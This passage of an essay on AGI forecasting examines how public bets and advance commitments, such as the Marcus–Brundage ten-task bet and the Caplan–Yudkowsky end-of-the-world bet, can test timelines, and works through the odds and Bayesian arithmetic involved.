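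The expert panel's forecasts show why the step from milestones to AGI is hard. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by 2030. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms at least 90% of professionals on nearly all the tasks in every office job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and gave a median date of 2050 if that happened. (Someone who held both views would not reach an overall 50% chance until some time between 2050 and 2065.)

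Suppose AI reaches eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the expert predicted. If the expert was wrong only about software and still expects the remaining work to take twenty years, the AGI forecast moves from 2050 to 2048. If AI is progressing twice as fast as the expert thought in every respect, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 become 12, and the forecast moves to 2038. The early milestone fits both explanations equally well. To choose between them, the expert would need evidence about the work that comes after software, such as whether AI is also ahead of schedule at running projects or dealing with clients.

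A more direct test will be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1, and both groups can say they expected it.

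## Bets and promises made in advance

None of the experts or superforecasters will lose money over what Bostrom says by 2030. A bet penalizes whoever is wrong. It also requires two people who disagree to settle the terms beforehand and choose someone to decide who won.

Suppose again that forecaster A gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by some date and forecaster B gives it 5%. They could bet at 4 to 1, with A staking $20 that it will arrive by then and B staking $80 that it won't. By A's forecast, A has a 40% chance of winning $80 and a 60% chance of losing $20, for an average gain of $20. By B's forecast, B gains $15 on average. Both should accept, because odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 20%, which lies between theirs. Anyone who hears about the bet learns that A's probability is above 20% and B's is below it, but not by how much.

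*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a real bet at these odds. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a second sceptic, Andrew Ho, staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. They agreed to use official figures, and to count only humans in the population if those figures someday include AI systems. They also agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. The enforcement is weaker, since nobody has put money in escrow and the parties will choose an arbiter only if they need one. The bet also doesn't cover AGI itself, which could exist for years without producing growth like that.

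An offer to bet can show that a forecast is vague even if nobody accepts it. In one online discussion, someone gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader offered to bet $3,000 against $1,000 that it wouldn't happen. Someone then asked in another comment whether plumbing is knowledge work.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The best-known bet on short timelines dates from 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks, none of which needs a robot. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

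| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write legal briefs without made-up cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

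If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage breaks even only if he has a 91% chance of winning, because it takes 10 wins of $2,000 to cover one loss of $20,000. Soon after the bet began, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. By their estimate, he should have expected to lose about $16,000. Marcus and Brundage rightly warn readers not to infer Marcus's own probability from the odds, since anyone who gave Brundage less than a 91% chance would want Marcus's side.

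Both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

They left the result to a panel of judges with broad discretion, who will decide whether AI could do each task at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if no company has tried it. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't qualify. They clarified the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. Success now means converting 20 out of 20 papers that rely only on mathematics already in computer-readable libraries, or close to it.

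In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". Brundage doesn't appear to have published a running score. Marcus's count was already hard to defend, and it became harder that month when OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but solving a Millennium problem is about as close as the field gets, so judges would need a good reason not to count it. The proof task also looks achievable, because mathematics suits AI well.

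Brundage still needs eight of the tasks, so if AI writes no Pulitzer-calibre book or Oscar-calibre screenplay, he must win all the others, and several of those demand great reliability. Marcus's first complaint about current systems is that they make things up, which would disqualify the biographies and the legal briefs. The video game task may be difficult too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game, though a board game is only a rough stand-in for a video game. On long creative work, *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's earlier prediction about whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with at least ten hours of play that was as good as an admired existing one. Two AI models asked to judge the prediction agreed that this clearly hadn't happened yet.

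So Marcus looks more likely to win than his opponent's odds imply, but that doesn't mean AI has done none of the tasks on the list. In early 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, he allowed that AI might complete up to four of them by the end of that year.

Marcus has not been able to get Musk to bet on his forecasts. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) made the first offer. When Musk forecast in 2024 that AI would soon be smarter than any one person, Marcus offered $1 million, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising it to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million when Musk moved his date to the end of 2027. Musk answered neither of the million-dollar offers. His silence shows little about what he believes, because he is too rich to care about the money and would give a critic publicity by accepting. But he could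 have named a test he would accept without risking any money.

People with short timelines also offer bets, as *AI 2027* did. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, in response to Burja's claim on a podcast that it would take 20 to 50. At these odds, the same as Brundage's, its author needed to be 91% sure to break even. The author apologised for the small stake, having given up a well-paid engineering job three years earlier to work on AI safety.

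### A bet that the sceptics conceded early

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum with many contributors who worry about AI, gave AI a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with a list of seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, or at 3 to 1 in their favour that no more than one would happen by the start of 2030.

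Four of the milestones were high scores on MMLU, MATH, a set of competition coding problems, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run costing about $1 billion, a robot that could reliably do the dishes, and Tesla cars that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted: Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the 2026 deadline. Barnett had not yet formally lost, but he thought he almost certainly would, and he didn't think winning on a technicality would be interesting.

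He admitted that his mistake came from relying on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded it, he found that many of its problems were routine and that the previous record of 6.9% came from GPT-2, an early language model. After reviewing all seven milestones, he still defended only his doubts about the dishwashing robot.

Several readers objected to the odds. Helm-Burger's side of the 2030 bet made sense only for someone who gave two or more milestones at least a 75% chance, but the post that provoked the offer had given AGI only 30%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30% should give them far more. His own side was worth taking with only a 25% chance of winning, and he took it while expecting to lose. People who treat a bet as a forecast can therefore conclude the opposite of what the bettor expects.

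Another reader wanted to take the bet on condition that a deliberate slowdown by the major labs would void it. When someone asked whether the months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 before releasing it already counted as such a slowdown, the reader wasn't sure.

After losing the bet, Barnett shortened his timelines by an amount that depended on how AGI was defined. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median moved from about 2030 to 2025. For AI that radically transforms human life, it moved from about 2070 to 2047, as he still expected delays from regulation, war or other setbacks. One reader argued that he should now accept the original claim about three to seven years, but he disagreed. The parties to the bet had agreed only on who would pay, so it couldn't settle what the loser should conclude.

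### Why betting on catastrophe is awkward

Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone has no reason to accept an ordinary bet on it, because they couldn't collect if they won. Less extreme outcomes can also make money worth much less, or nothing. Helm-Burger avoided the problem by betting on frightening progress rather than on the catastrophe, so he could still collect.

The usual way to make a bet on catastrophe workable is to have the doubter pay first. The believer can spend the money before any catastrophe, and repays a larger sum if the world survives. If the believer receives $100 and gives catastrophe a 40% chance, they see a 60% chance of having to repay, so a fair repayment is 100 ÷ 0.6, or about $167, ignoring interest. If they gave catastrophe a 10% chance, a fair repayment would be about $111.

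The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in 2017. Caplan explains the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that humans don't control has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

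Without interest, doubling the money implies a 50% chance of catastrophe. But the loan lasts about 13 years, and the implied probability is very sensitive to what else the two men could do with the money. These are the probabilities at which the bet breaks even under different assumptions, with interest rates measured above inflation:

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| No interest | 50% |
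| 2% interest | 35% |
| 4% interest | 17% |
| 5.5% interest | 0% |
| 2% interest, and the doubter sees a 10% risk of not being repaid | 28% for the doubter |
| 2% interest, and the believer values money now 25% more than money later | 19% for the believer |

A doubter whose probability is below the break-even figure should want the bet, as should a believer whose probability is above it. Caplan considers catastrophe so unlikely that he calls this mainly a bet that interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Choosing the rate can be difficult. In another negotiation over a bet on AI, a sceptic rejected 4.5% because shares might return about 10% a year.

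Ordinary loans are a bigger problem for the believer. Someone who could borrow $100 for 13 years at 3% above inflation would owe $147, and wouldn't have to repay that either if the world ended. The ordinary loan is better than owing $200, however likely the catastrophe is. Kokotajlo reached this conclusion in 2020 while looking for a way to bet on his short timelines. He didn't need money but wanted knowledge and help, so he suggested a trade. For five years, capable people with longer timelines would act as if his were right, and after that he would act as if theirs were right.

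Default risk can also look like disagreement about catastrophe. A doubter who considers doom impossible but sees a 40% chance that the borrower won't repay should demand the same $167 as in the first example. A believer who spends the money, as intended, may well have trouble repaying it.

For these reasons, people who make such bets often care about something besides expected profit. Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom, has made two. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes paying him $250 in return for $500 in 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes the larger bet, with someone who put the chance of human extinction at about one in ten million a year and wanted to raise more money for animal welfare. When a commenter suggested that Colbourn could have found much better financial terms, Colbourn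 answered that he also wanted to show how serious he was, and that a smaller sum wouldn't have had the same impact.

### Agreeing now on what 2028 will mean

Promises can serve some of the same purpose as bets without money. In 2025 another LessWrong post asked readers to consider chilling out in 2028. The post argued that if the world still felt basically the same by then, people who had been expecting doom should stop and reconsider. The author was addressing people whose alarm came more from emotional habit than from evidence, and thought that campaigners who relied on such alarm should reconsider too.

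One reader, whose median for transformative AI was 2030–2032, replied that in 2028 they would still feel they had only a few years left, unless something had clearly blocked AI's progress. They added that a lot depended on what "feels basically like today" means.

The test needs a judge because two very different results could satisfy it. Suppose the reader gave a 75% chance to there being no AGI before 2028, and a sceptic gave 95%. If none arrives, the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.3 to 1, and the reader has little reason to relax. Suppose also that the reader gave a 10% chance to AI barely improving after 2025, and the sceptic gave 50%. That result would favour the sceptic by 5 to 1. By December 2026 AI had already improved far too much for the second result to be possible, yet daily life for many people feels much the same. Without a judge, both sides could claim in 2028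 that the test had gone their way.

Some sceptics have also put their predictions on record. Lunt (2025) published *My AI Predictions for 2027* after imagining gloating at Christmas 2027 and realising that this wouldn't count without a public record. Lunt predicted that by the end of that year AI would not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, would not have fully automated AI research, and would not have started "meaningfully self-improving". Lunt also predicted that people would by then broadly acknowledge that language models had reached a plateau. Lunt's main reason was that these models are good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but bad at making new connections, and that fixing this would require a different architecture.

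Several of these predictions can clearly fail. METR's report on Anthropic already counts against the one about self-improvement, and the mathematical results count against Lunt's prediction that AI would produce no important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". That exception is a hedge that could excuse almost any discovery. Lunt also expected AI to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027, which is close to one of the tasks Marcus bet on. Lunt gave no probabilities, and wrote that being wrong about the date wouldn't change what people should do about AI safety.

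*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* has an unambiguous date in its title, and a reader responded by offering to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The definition of AGI still matters, because a sceptic can make such a prediction very safe by requiring AGI to learn from a single example whenever a person can, or to match people who get a task right 99.999% of the time.

Economic measures avoid that argument. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, quotes a wager in which a sceptic named Freddie wins only if a long list of conditions all hold on 14 February 2029. For example, US unemployment must be no higher than 18%, GDP must be no more than 35% above its February 2026 level, and no official job category may have lost half its jobs. zeshen backed everything except the last, because some categories are so small that they could easily shrink that much for reasons unrelated to AI. Requiring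 every condition to hold helps the other side. With ten independent conditions, each 97% likely to hold, the sceptic would have only a 74% chance of winning.

### A model commitment

The Marcus–Brundage bet partly commits both men to what they will conclude from the result. They agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they don't say what Brundage should conclude if AI manages only five. A fuller commitment would cover each outcome.

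A hypothetical forecaster gives equal weight to two theories. On the fast theory, AI will soon take over AI research, and AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. On the slow theory, that chance is 5%. The forecaster's overall probability is the average, 40%.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system completes at least 90 of 100 week-long office projects as well as a typical professional, for no more than the professional's pay |
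| Probability | 40% |
| Date | By the end of 31 December 2028, UTC |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown delays AI by more than six months; delays of one to six months extend the deadline by the same amount; I give this condition an 85% chance of holding |
| Judge | Three people named today, one chosen by me, one by a critic and one by both; they select the projects and grade them without knowing who did the work |
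| If it happens | I raise my confidence in the fast theory from 50% to 94% and support emergency limits on AI research |
| If it doesn't | I lower my confidence in the fast theory to 21%, publish new dates on that basis and stop calling for emergency limits |
| If the condition fails | I score my 85%, leave the 40% unscored and publish a new forecast |

Bayes' rule gives the 94% and the 21%. A miss had a 25% chance under the fast theory and a 95% chance under the slow theory, so after a miss the probability of the fast theory is 25 / (25 + 95), or 21%.

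The forecaster will learn other things before 2029, and some of them may justify a different number. For example, completing 85 projects would be a miss, but a much better result for the fast theory than completing 20. The forecaster can move away from 21%, as long as they start from it and explain each adjustment. A critic who gave the event 5% should sign a matching commitment, including what they will concede if the system completes 90.
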